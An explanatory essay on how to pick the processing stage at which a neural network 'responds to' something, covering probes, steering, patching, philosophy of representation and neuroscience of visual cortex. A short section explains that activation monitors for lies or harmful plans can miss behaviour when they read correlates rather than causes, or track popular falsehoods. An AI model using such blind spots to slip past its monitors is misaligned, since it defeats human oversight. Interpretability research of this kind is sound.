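# Which stage of a neural network's processing counts as what the model responds to

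## The stages of a network and the question of which one matters

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a predicted word or a label, through many successive processing steps called layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern each layer, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large stock of examples. People who study trained networks often say that a model "sees", "detects" or "responds to" a face, a country or a false statement. Such a claim is incomplete unless it specifies a stage of processing, because dozens of intermediate states lie between input and output, and many of them vary with the face or the country. Philosophers and neuroscientists face the same choice of stage when they describe perception in people and animals. In artificial networks,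 researchers can now study the choice experimentally, because they can read any intermediate number, change it and run the network again.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes the sentence "My sister has always wanted to visit France", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This example treats each of the eight words as one token. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, then supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives sizes typical of a small model: about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and about 768 numbers in each vector. At this point the vector for "France" reflects only that word, not the rest of the sentence. Older designs add a second vector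 that encodes the token's position in the sentence, while newer ones introduce position at a later step.

From here on, every position in the sentence has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

```
x_mid  = x + attention(x)
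x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)
```

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it.

Attention moves information between positions. For a receiving position i and a sending position j, the layer computes a query vector q from i and a key vector k from j, and scores the pair as q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives a weighted sum of what the other positions send. The vector at "France" can then reflect that the sentence is about a place somebody hopes to visit. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately.

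Each position in the sentence can draw only on itself and earlier positions (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024), so the vectors at "My" through "visit" are computed without the word "France". The vector at "visit" may still contain something about France as a prediction, since the model is predicting the next word at that position.

After the last layer, a final matrix multiplies the vector at each position and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After "France", the most likely continuation is probably a full stop or a word like "because". If the text goes on with "The capital of that country is", attention has to move information about the country from the earlier position to the later ones, and "Paris" should then get the highest probability.

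Even for eight words, there are many places to look. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of the models examined in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers at each position, which makes about 800,000 numbers in the residual stream alone (8 × 28 × 3,584). *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) measures eight places inside each layer and finds that the choice of place could matter as much as the choice of layer. A full answer to "which stage?" would name a layer, a position and a place within the layer, but most studies vary only the layer.

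### Activations, probes and interventions

An activation is what the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Activations differ with every input, whereas weights stay fixed after training. For example, the 3,584 numbers at "France" after layer 10 are an activation, and they change if the sentence ends in "China" instead.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations, without changing the network. To test whether layer 10 distinguishes France from other countries, a researcher collects many sentences that mention a country, records the activation h at the country's position in each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for France and negative otherwise. This is a linear probe, the most common kind. Researchers usually measure how decodable the property is at that layer by the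 probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training. That accuracy also depends on the probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a more powerful probe can recover more from the same activation, and researchers disagree about how to correct for this.

Interventions change an activation in the middle of a run and let the remaining layers continue from the changed value. Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes a component, a whole layer, or the part of h that lies along v. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run, such as a run on the same sentence with "China". If the output changes in the expected way, the replaced activation had some part in producing the original output. A probe can't establish this because it reads the activation without changing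 it.

### Three questions in one

"What does the model respond to?" can be a question about a thing in the world. For "France", the candidates include the country, the word, the six letters somebody typed and the token's number in the vocabulary. These nearly always occur together in ordinary text, so an activation that correlates with one correlates with all of them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", describes the same difficulty in the visual cortex. A cell that fires at a light patch next to a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. If representing means only carrying information, the cell represents all three at once. *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, an essay in The Transmitter, points out that people see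 objects and do not think about the photons on the retina, although their nervous systems process the photons too. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among the links of such a causal chain the distality problem.

The question can also mean where in the network the relevant state is. Someone may be certain that the model represents France the country, not the word, and still not know whether to look in layer 3 or layer 20. Baker and colleagues separate conditions that researchers often treat as one. A state can carry information about France without holding it in a format that later steps could easily use, and even information in a usable format may have no effect on what the network does next.

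Finally, we have to specify what counts as a response. It may be the next word, the answer to a question, a report about what the model has just read, or an action such as booking a flight. These responses depend on the country to different degrees. A full stop could follow almost any country's name as well as it follows "France", but the answer "Paris" requires the country to be France. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage. The model's answers to questions about the language changed to match, but when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Baker and colleagues note that a response need not be visible from outside, since a state may affect only another internal process,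 such as memory.

### Five candidate criteria

Suppose that the outside thing is the country France and the response is the answer "Paris". The internal stage is still open. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) complains that the choice of layer in probing work is often ad hoc, and that it confuses where a network stores a concept with where a probe recovers it best. At least five criteria are available. The stage that counts could be:

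- the earliest stage where information about the country is present;
- the stage where the country is easiest to decode;
- the stage where changing the country changes the response;
- the stage where the network settles on one interpretation of its input;
- the stage whose content the model can report.

For the sentence about the sister, the earliest stage is the embedding, before any layer has run, because the lookup table gives "France" its own vector. More generally, each layer computes its state from the one before, so processing can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot create any. If "present" means recoverable by any method, the criterion therefore always picks the input. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but in a form that needs much further processing. The criterion becomes more informative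 when the method is limited, for example to a linear probe. If the sentence had ended in "the country whose capital is Paris", no token would name France, and a linear probe would presumably fail until attention had brought "capital" and "Paris" together.

How easily a property can be decoded may barely change from layer to layer. A probe for the word "France" may be almost perfectly accurate from the embedding onward, and then a tiny difference in accuracy decides which layer counts as best. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) therefore distinguishes the best layer from the earliest layer that is nearly as good. For less obvious properties, accuracy can peak well inside the network, and Odonnat and colleagues found that the final layer, the usual place to probe, is often not the best one.

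We can also replace the activation at "France" with the one from the same sentence about China. Right after the embedding, this is equivalent to typing a different word, and the answer should become "Beijing". After the last layer, it can affect only the word that follows "France", because no attention step remains to carry the change to the positions that produce the answer. The replacement therefore works over a range of layers, and where that range ends depends on the response. The range need not include the layer where a probe does best. When Wang and colleagues studied emotions instead of countries, their probe did best at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the last layer, while steering had its largest effect at layer 20. In another of their three models, steering had its largest effect at a later layer than the one where the probe did best. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025)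 reports a similar mismatch in a vision model that counts objects.

An ordinary mention of France is unambiguous, so the network has nothing to settle. "Visit Georgia" would be a better test, as it could mean the country or the American state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more controlled test on forty sentences, including the sister's. The researchers replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of (1 − α) parts of one country and α parts of another, and varied α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38 percent of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. No text that a user types produces such a mixed embedding, so it is unclear how far this result applies to ambiguity in normal language. "Settling"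 also has a second sense. *Geometric Evolution Maps* selects the layer after which the direction for a concept stops turning from layer to layer, which describes how the network represents the concept across many sentences, not how it resolves the meaning of a single sentence.

The study of Claude models places the content that a model can report in a middle band, from about 38 to about 92 percent of depth. After that, the activations mostly reflect the word the model is about to output. The band starts at the point of settling, but content can meet one criterion without meeting the other. The same model broke lines of text at the right width while its reportable content contained no character count, so it was using a quantity that it could not state at that moment. The band's boundaries were measured with a readout tool that the study introduced, and the tool may miss reportable content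 in earlier layers.

### Why the choice matters in practice

A monitor is a program that reads a model's activations during use and raises an alarm at signs of trouble, such as a lie or a harmful plan. Its builder has to choose which stage of the network it reads. For example, a travel assistant might be forbidden to book trips to a certain country. A probe on an early layer will recognise the country very reliably, but it will also go off whenever a customer mentions that their sister wants to go there. The builder wants to detect bookings, and a mention of the country is a poor sign of one.

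Probes for truth raise a similar worry. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 percent of outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent. A monitor can work without reading a cause of the behaviour, as long as what it reads correlates with the behaviour. But that correlation may fail in situations the builder never tested, and the monitor would then miss the behaviour or raise false alarms.

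The answer has a different use in explaining errors. Suppose the model wrongly completes "The capital of that country is" with "Madrid". Perhaps some state stood for Spain and the later layers handled it correctly. Baker and colleagues call this misrepresentation, in contrast to misuse, where the state is correct but a later step goes wrong. Their example of misuse is a person in prism glasses who reaches to the side of an object even though the visual system still contains the information needed to find it.

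A probe that finds "France" in the middle layers is not enough to show misuse. The output stage may fail to use information that is there, or the probe may have found a pattern that accompanies the information but that the output stage never uses. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, reports that steering along the probe's direction changed nothing at any strength tested, while patching in the whole state from another input had an effect, but only at particular layers. An engineer who trusted the probe alone would try to repair the output stage, even though the fault may lie earlier.

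## Philosophical arguments about the link that is perceived or represented

When a person sees a dog, light reflected from the dog enters the eye, forms a pattern on the retina and sets off a series of neural states that leads to the belief that a dog is there. The dog causes this belief, but so do the light, the retinal pattern and every neural state in between. Why is the belief about the dog and not about one of the other causes? The same question arises for an activation deep inside a neural network.

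### Why causation does not select the object

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961) that a person sees an object only if the object helps to cause the person's experience. Suppose there is a clock on a shelf, and it looks that way to someone, but only because an experimenter is stimulating the person's brain. The experience would stay the same if somebody removed the clock. The person does not see the clock, even though the experience matches what is on the shelf.

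Grice saw, however, that causing an experience is not enough to make something the object seen. The sun and the person's own eyes also help cause the experience, and the person sees neither of them. He answered with an example. A seen object must cause the experience in the way that a hand, held up in good light, makes it look as if there is a hand, and specialists can find out what that way is. But a specialist would find a chain of causes running from the hand through light, the retina and the optic nerve to the cortex, and nothing in that chain marks the hand as the thing seen. We pick the hand because we already know that people see hands. Neural networks offer no comparable case on which everybody agrees, so an appeal to examples helps even less with them.

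### The distality problem and the disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory of representation is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, separate two problems for theories of this kind with a diagram:

```
        X or Y
          ⇑
Cd  →  X  →  Cp  →  B
```

B stands for the occurrence of some internal state b. X is a dog in view, and Y is a fox at a distance, which sometimes sets off the same state. Cp, the proximal cause, is a pattern on the retina. Cd, the distal cause, is something further back, such as the owner opening the door. The single arrows represent causation. The double arrow represents the logical implication from "there is a dog" to "there is a dog or a distant fox".

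The distality problem, which concerns the row, is to explain what makes b about X rather than an earlier or later link in the chain. The disjunction problem, which concerns the upward arrow, is to explain what makes b about dogs rather than dogs-or-distant-foxes. A theory that can't solve the disjunction problem can't account for error, because a person who mistook a distant fox for a dog would be right that a dog or a distant fox was there. Treating b as about the pattern on the retina has a similar effect, since that pattern is present whichever animal produced it.

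Roche and Sober ask whether probabilities could determine what a state represents, once we know which things can cause it. One rule picks the cause X with the highest Pr(X | B), where B is the occurrence of the state. Suppose the state occurs a hundred times, ninety times because of a dog and ten times because of a distant fox. The animal faces the viewer half the time and stands side-on the other half, and the two views produce different retinal patterns. The dog scores 0.9 and each retinal pattern scores 0.5, so the dog ranks above either pattern alone. But "dog or distant fox" scores 1, and so does "one pattern or the other".

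Another rule picks the cause that makes the state most probable, that is, the X with the highest Pr(B | X). This takes care of the foxes. Pr(B | X or Y) is an average of Pr(B | X) and Pr(B | Y), so if dogs set off the state more reliably than distant foxes do, the dog beats the disjunction. Unfortunately, the same arithmetic favours the retina. Roche and Sober assume that Cp screens off X from B: once we know whether the pattern is present, the dog makes no further difference to the probability of b. It follows that

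```
Pr(B | X) = Pr(B | Cp) · Pr(Cp | X) + Pr(B | not Cp) · Pr(not Cp | X)
```

This is again an average of two numbers, and Pr(B | Cp) is the larger. If the pattern triggers the state 95 percent of the time, its absence triggers the state 5 percent of the time, and a dog produces the pattern 80 percent of the time, then Pr(B | X) is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The probability given the retinal pattern is higher, at 0.95, and some proximal link will always have the higher probability for the same reason.

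Roche and Sober examine seven basic rules and 240 combinations of them, and prove that none handles both problems. They don't conclude that every purely probabilistic theory must fail, because they think one response to the result has some promise. They also quote an example from Artiga and Sebastián. Neuroscientists usually take certain cells in the brain's fusiform face area to represent faces. But these cells probably depend even more closely on earlier neural activity in the thalamus, so a theory based on the closest statistical dependence would imply that they represent the thalamus. By the same reasoning, a state in layer 20 of an artificial network would represent layer 19.

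### Several routes to one object

Many theories appeal to biological function as well as causation. According to the philosopher Karen Neander's informational teleosemantics, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A system has this function if natural selection favoured earlier systems of its kind partly because they responded in the same way. Neander's main example is a group of cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2), that fire when a small, elongated object moves lengthwise. The object is often a worm, and the toad tries to catch it.

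Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* explains that functions alone don't solve the distality problem. The toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to patterns of light on the retina. If natural selection favoured it for responding to worms in this way, it has both functions. Neander proposed choosing the link that the others carry information about. A worm-shaped retinal pattern carries information about a worm, but not the other way round, so the rule picks the worm. However, the rule can pick a link too early in the causal chain. If an insect turned red whenever it ate potassium, and toads hunted red insects because they needed potassium, the colour would carry information about the potassium. The toad's visual state would then represent the potassium inside the insect, whereas Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible properties.

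In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson defends a different answer, which Fred Dretske gave in 1986. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce an internal state R. R can't be about the retinal pattern, because R also occurs without one, and it can't be about the sound for the same reason. The snake is the obvious thing the two cases have in common. Dretske accepted that this argument doesn't settle what the internal state is about in an organism with a single detector, such as a bacterium that steers by an internal magnet.

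Dretske argued that a finite list of stimuli, such as "this retinal pattern or that sound", can't give R a content that stays the same over time, because some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns that a certain smell goes with snakes, the smell will produce R too, so the list of possible triggers is open-ended. Garson goes further and denies that R is about such a list even at a single moment, because no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to exactly those stimuli. In his view, the mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the learning process recruits.

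Another objection is that "whatever stimuli the learning process recruits" itself describes something proximal, and covers every case without listing any. A defender would presumably reply that the learning process recruits these stimuli because they accompany snakes, and that the rat benefits from avoiding snakes, not smells. That seems right, but the argument then relies heavily on the benefit to the rat and less on the number of routes.

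### Constancy within a single sense

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, looks for the necessary variety in sensory input within a single sense. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same while the sensory input changes. For example, an elongated object one centimetre high produces an image of 2 degrees on the toad's retina from some way off and 32 degrees from very close, but the T5(2) cells respond in both cases. The object is present each time, while the retinal pattern varies.

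Schulte adds two conditions. The content must be the most natural of the state's normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. This excludes "a 2-degree image or a 4-degree image or …". If several equally natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate one, so the toad that hunts red insects represents the colour and not the potassium.

Garson raises three objections:

- The argument from constancy works for any mechanism that turns many inputs into one state, including one that combines sight and sound. Schulte gives no reason for requiring a constancy mechanism in particular.
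- The naturalness condition is ad hoc. It produces the right answer, but it doesn't follow from anything else in the theory, whereas Dretske only had to observe that some animals learn new signs.
- The red insect doesn't raise the distality problem. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the dispute is over which property it represents the insect as having.

Garson expects some to answer his first objection by saying that Schulte only set out to explain sensory perception. The disagreement is then about how much generality matters in a theory. The last objection depends on how we define the problem. In Roche and Sober's diagram, picking a cause that is too far back is as wrong as picking one that is too close, and some causes that are too far back, such as the owner who opened the door, are not properties of the object. A theory still needs some way to exclude causes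 that are too far back. Schulte replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that Garson's criticisms fail, and he also discussed the Dretskean alternative.

Balthazar asks how a constancy mechanism works. Suppose two surfaces fill the whole view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is grey and reflects half. A simple visual system treats the region that sends the most light to the eye as white, and judges the other in proportion.

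| Lighting | Light falling on A, B | Light reaching the eye from A, B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6, 6 | 6, 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3, 9 | 3, 4.5 | B |

A looks white in both the bright and dim cases, although half as much light comes from A in the dim case. This is constancy. The absolute amount of light differs between the cases, but they share a proximal fact: the light from A is the brightest in view. The system works by detecting this relation, so the same proximal cause is present whenever the system is in that state. In uneven light, a surface that isn't white can send the brightest light in view, and the system then enters the same state.

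Schulte could say that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest region in view. Balthazar answers that surface colour also involves relations at the physical level. An electron absorbs light of a given energy only if that energy matches the gap between its orbital and a vacant one. We could instead treat colour as a single disposition to reflect light, but very different physical structures produce this disposition, so it looks disjunctive at the level of those structures. The "least disjunctive" criterion therefore doesn't clearly favour the surface over the light.

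The point about constancy applies well beyond colour. Any mechanism that works only from sensory input has to respond to some property of that input, however complicated. This holds exactly in an artificial network that runs without randomness, because every activation is a mathematical function of the tokens. If an activation supposedly represents France, some property of token sequences is also present whenever the activation is. The variety of inputs that produce the activation can't rule out that it represents this property instead of France. To rule that out, we would have to appeal to something else, such as what the activation is for.

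### What the rest of the system needs

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from a state's consumers, the parts of a system that use it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, count her 1984 book among the classic sources of teleosemantics and stress that content depends on what the system is set up to do with a state, as well as on what produces it. In the toad, the T5(2) activity guides the snap, and the snap feeds the toad only if there is food in front of it, whatever the pattern on its retina. On this view, the state represents the condition its consumers need to do their job, which is a condition in the world.

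A consumer theory deals with Balthazar's proximal relation, because being the brightest region in view does nothing for an animal that needs a white flower, for example. But the theory has difficulty with the toad, which snaps at a moving strip of cardboard and whose cells do not respond to food that does not move in the right way. Neander therefore held that the state represents a small elongated moving object, not food. The toad's snap also depends on many other conditions, such as the worm not being poisonous, and a consumer theory has to explain why these are not part of the content.

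In a neural network, the later layers are the consumers of a state. What they need depends on what counts as success. The training procedure provides at least one measure of success for a trained network, though it may not be the measure that interests us.

### Quine and Davidson

The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson had a similar dispute about the meaning of sentences. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Quine located the evidence for a translation at the nerve endings. The stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" consists of the patterns of stimulation that would prompt a speaker to agree to it and those that would prompt disagreement. Quine wanted to explain how people get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world, and an account that began with rabbits would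 assume part of what he wanted to explain.

Davidson objected in *Meaning, Truth and Evidence* (1990) that two speakers could have the same stimulation in different surroundings. Suppose someone's nerves respond to a warthog exactly as mine respond to a rabbit, and they say "Gavagai" whenever a warthog passes. By Quine's standard, I should translate this as "rabbit". The speaker would then be wrong about nearly every warthog, although nothing seems wrong with how they use the word. Davidson concluded that the word's meaning depends on the warthog.

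Quine placed the stimulus at the sensory surface, but no two people have matching nerve endings, so it is unclear what "the same stimulation" means across speakers. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he kept the stimulus at the surface but gave up the requirement that stimulations match between people. He later suggested that natural selection has given people similar standards of similarity, so that they agree about rabbits without matching nerve endings.

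Davidson used a second person to choose among the distal causes. When a teacher hears a child say "table", the relevant cause is where the line from the child toward the table meets the line from the teacher toward the table. This excludes each person's retina, which the other doesn't share, but not causes further back, such as the carpenter who made the table, who also lies on both lines. The teacher narrows the choice by finding tables similar to each other and looking for a match between them and the child's responses. Researchers do something comparable when they collect the inputs that activate some part of a network and ask what these have in common. The label they choose depends partly on which similarities they notice.

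### Harding's conditions for a component of a network

So far we have taken some internal state for granted and asked what it represents. A researcher with a network also has to establish that a given state represents anything. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for the activations at a chosen place in a network to represent a property:

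- **Information**: the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use**: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation**: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding aims to make them testable. She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

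In one of her examples, BERT, a language model from Google, has to complete the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". The right word is "waves", because the subject is "man", even though the plural "children" is closer to the verb. Suppose a researcher thinks that the activation at some layer represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

The information condition calls for a probe. Harding measures information as the reduction in uncertainty about the property Z once the activation h is known:

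```
I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)
```

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the uncertainty about a subject's number, H(Z), is 1 bit. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss (cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts) can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty that remains given the activations. An average loss of 0.2 bits would therefore show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

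The use condition requires an intervention that Harding calls "ablate", in which the researcher changes the activation so that probes become less certain about the grammatical number. For example, a probe that gave "singular" a probability of 99 percent might now give it 50 percent, which raises its uncertainty from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit. Every probe that could plausibly stand in for how the later layers read the activation should become less certain, because nobody knows in advance how those layers read it. The change should also leave other information intact, because if it scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure, the model might fail for that reason instead.

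If the activation represents number and the model uses it, "waves" and "wave" should now be about equally likely. A decline in performance alone would not be enough to show this. Harding gives the example of a model that switches from "is" to "was" but still avoids "were". Its answer is worse, but the verb still agrees with the subject in number.

As an example of misrepresentation, we can suppose that BERT had preferred "wave", perhaps because of "children". The test called "correct" pushes the activation towards the true value. When the true value is certain, Harding's distance measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "singular". Raising that probability from 10 to 90 percent reduces the divergence from about 3.3 bits to about 0.15. If the model now prefers "waves", the activation had misrepresented the number. If it still prefers "wave",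 either the error arose elsewhere or the intervention did not change number in the form the model uses. Harding illustrates this test with a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. These examples are illustrations, not experimental results.

Experiments can only approximate these tests, since nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding also accepts that when two properties nearly always occur together, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The tests can rule out a stage but may leave more than one, because they apply to one place in the network at a time. If information about the subject's grammatical number passes through layers 5 to 15, and the activations at each of these layers pass all the tests, then they all represent it.

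### Content from a place in a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from the whole computation and not from a single property. Their example is a task in which someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, i.e. both match or both differ. A simple procedure has four inputs and three further steps:

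```
B1 = 1 if the two shapes are the same, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if the two faces are the same, otherwise 0
C  = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

B2 represents whether the faces match because of its place in the procedure. Its value depends on whether they match, and the answer depends on its value. B2 can also be wrong: if both pairs match and we set B2 to 0 by hand, C changes to 0 and the answer is incorrect.

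A neural network can carry out this procedure even if no single unit corresponds to B2. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which x₃ and x₄ encode the faces. One unit computes x₃ − x₄ and another computes x₄ − x₃, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The two outputs are equal exactly when the faces are the same. Neither unit is enough on its own, since each can output 0 when the faces differ. The pair serves as B2 and therefore represents sameness.

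In trained networks the match usually appears only after a researcher has re-described the activations, for instance by rotating the space that they form. How much re-description to allow is an open question. If we allow a lot, a network may count as containing B2 even though no layer or group of units corresponds to it, and then "at which stage?" has no simple answer. Misrepresentation also becomes harder to pin down. When a network makes a mistake on one pair of faces, a more complicated procedure with that exception built in would describe the network perfectly, and on that description it makes no error. To speak of a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler procedure that fits slightly less well. (Causal abstraction, the theory behind this account, is also the basis of some activation-patching experiments.)

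The account is useful for the middle of a network, but it assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. Geiger and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of how they get it. Whether B2 is about faces or pixels depends on whether the inputs stand for faces or for patterns of pixels, so the distality problem still arises, but now at the network's inputs and outputs.

### Does a text model represent the world or text?

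For a language model trained only on text, the chain runs from the world to a writer, then to a text, and then to tokens and activations. Between France and an activation, for example, are people's beliefs about France and the sentences they wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether language models represent real-world entities or only grammatical and statistical properties of words. The paper separates this from the question of which internal state, or vehicle, does the representing.

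Dretske's argument gives some support to the view that a model responds to things in the world. The tokens of "France", "the country whose capital is Paris" and "Frankreich" differ, but they may produce a similar state, and a model can learn a new name for the country from a prompt. So the state is not tied to one string. But these strings could share a meaning or a pattern of use among writers, as well as a connection to the country. As with Balthazar's surfaces, there will also be some complicated property of the tokens that is present every time.

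The dispute between Quine and Davidson has a close parallel in language models. A resident of Paris, Texas, and a resident of Paris, France, can both type "It is cold in Paris today". Given the same tokens and no other context, a model has the same activations in both cases. On a proximal view, the content is therefore the same. On Davidson's view it may differ, but that depends on causes that the model shares with the person interpreting it, and in a conversation the most obvious shared cause is the text. The two cities are further back in the causal chain, and the model could distinguish them only through other clues in the text.

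Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a model's internal vectors could refer to things in the world without a human interpreter. Some researchers have pointed to structural similarities between the vectors and the world. Probes can recover the coordinates of cities from language models with better-than-chance accuracy, and GPT-3 could learn from a few examples to give numerical codes for colour names such as "forest green". Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that shared structure is not enough, because one set of things can be mapped onto another in many ways, and the existence of a mapping doesn't make one set refer to the other.

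Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that different models' internal structures grow more alike because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence is that two models tend to agree on which pairs of inputs are similar, and that this agreement grows as models improve. This shows at most that the models organise their inputs alike, and two models could agree perfectly while both represented habits of writing rather than reality. Landau and Keren also cite a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models have more opportunities to agree by chance, and that many of the reported effects disappeared once they corrected for this.

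A better argument for reference to the world comes from testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models are a further link in such chains of testimony. I think this works against the view that a chain through other people's words is too indirect for reference, but it doesn't establish which link the model represents. Uranium, what experts believe about it and the word "uranium" all belong to the chain, and someone who thinks the model represents only patterns of words can accept the whole example.

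Theories based on function could decide the matter, and they need not appeal to evolution. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Landau and Keren recommend for artificial systems, allows learning and feedback to establish functions. But the first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next token. If many writers repeat that people use only ten percent of their brains, the model does well by predicting that claim. In this case, the later layers require a state that tracks what people write. In most other cases, the true statement is also the common one, so a state that tracked either would work equally well.

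Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human feedback can give a model the right causal and historical relations to the world. As Harding describes their position, such training encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world. This seems plausible when the feedback depends on the facts, for example when a program has to run or a rater looks up the answer. But when raters simply reward what they believe, the facts still affect the reward only through the raters' beliefs.

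Harding avoids the question of whether a model represents the world or the text by specifying the task in advance and choosing properties of the sentence, such as grammatical number, for which the answer doesn't matter. It does matter for a property such as truth, because a monitor meant to detect false statements would miss a popular falsehood if the state it reads tracks what people usually write.

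## Recordings and stimulation in brains

Signals from the eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1), and from there to more than two dozen other visual areas. *Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998) describes two broad routes. One runs towards the parietal lobe, processes location and motion, and includes the middle temporal area (MT). The other runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, where many cells respond to whole objects such as faces. Many cells on both routes respond to their preferred stimulus even in an anaesthetised animal, which presumably sees nothing, so a response to a stimulus is not enough to link a cell to a percept.

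### Parker and Newsome's criteria

Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, list seven conditions for claiming that a set of cells plays a critical role in a percept. They call the list idealised, and expect confidence in the link to grow as the cells meet more of the conditions:

1. The experimenter measures the cells' responses and the subject's judgements in directly comparable ways.
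2. The cells fire differently for the stimuli that the subject has to tell apart, while the subject is doing the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the precision of the subject's judgements.
4. When the same stimulus appears repeatedly, chance variation in the firing predicts the judgement on each occasion.
5. Interfering with the firing, for example with an electric current, changes the judgements.
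6. The firing does not depend on which movement the subject uses to answer.
7. Removing some or all of the cells impairs perception, however slightly or briefly.

A probe's accuracy is evidence only of whether, and how reliably, the cells distinguish the stimuli. The rest of the evidence about what the subject responds to has to come from the subject's judgements and from interventions.

### Motion judgements and area MT

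Researchers have tested most of these conditions on one task. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together while the rest appear at random positions. The monkey then looks at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots moved in. More than 90 percent of MT cells fire most strongly when dots move in a particular direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, calculated how well an observer could do the task by comparing one cell's responses with those of an imaginary partner cell that preferred the opposite direction. For one cell, this observer needed 4.4 percent of the dots to move together to be right 82 percent of the time, while the monkey needed 6.1 percent. The two percentages were within a factor of two of each other for 76 percent of the 60 cells.

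A cell can be this sensitive without contributing anything to the judgement. Britten, Newsome and colleagues, in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, therefore looked at trials with the same stimulus but different answers. They defined a cell's choice probability as

```
CP = Pr(R_pref > R_opp)
```

where R_pref is the cell's response on a random trial on which the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction, and R_opp is its response on a random trial on which the monkey chose the opposite one. Suppose a cell fired 18, 22 and 25 times on three trials of the first kind and 17 and 20 times on two of the second. The first number is larger in five of the six possible pairs, so the choice probability is about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that the firing does not predict the choice at all.

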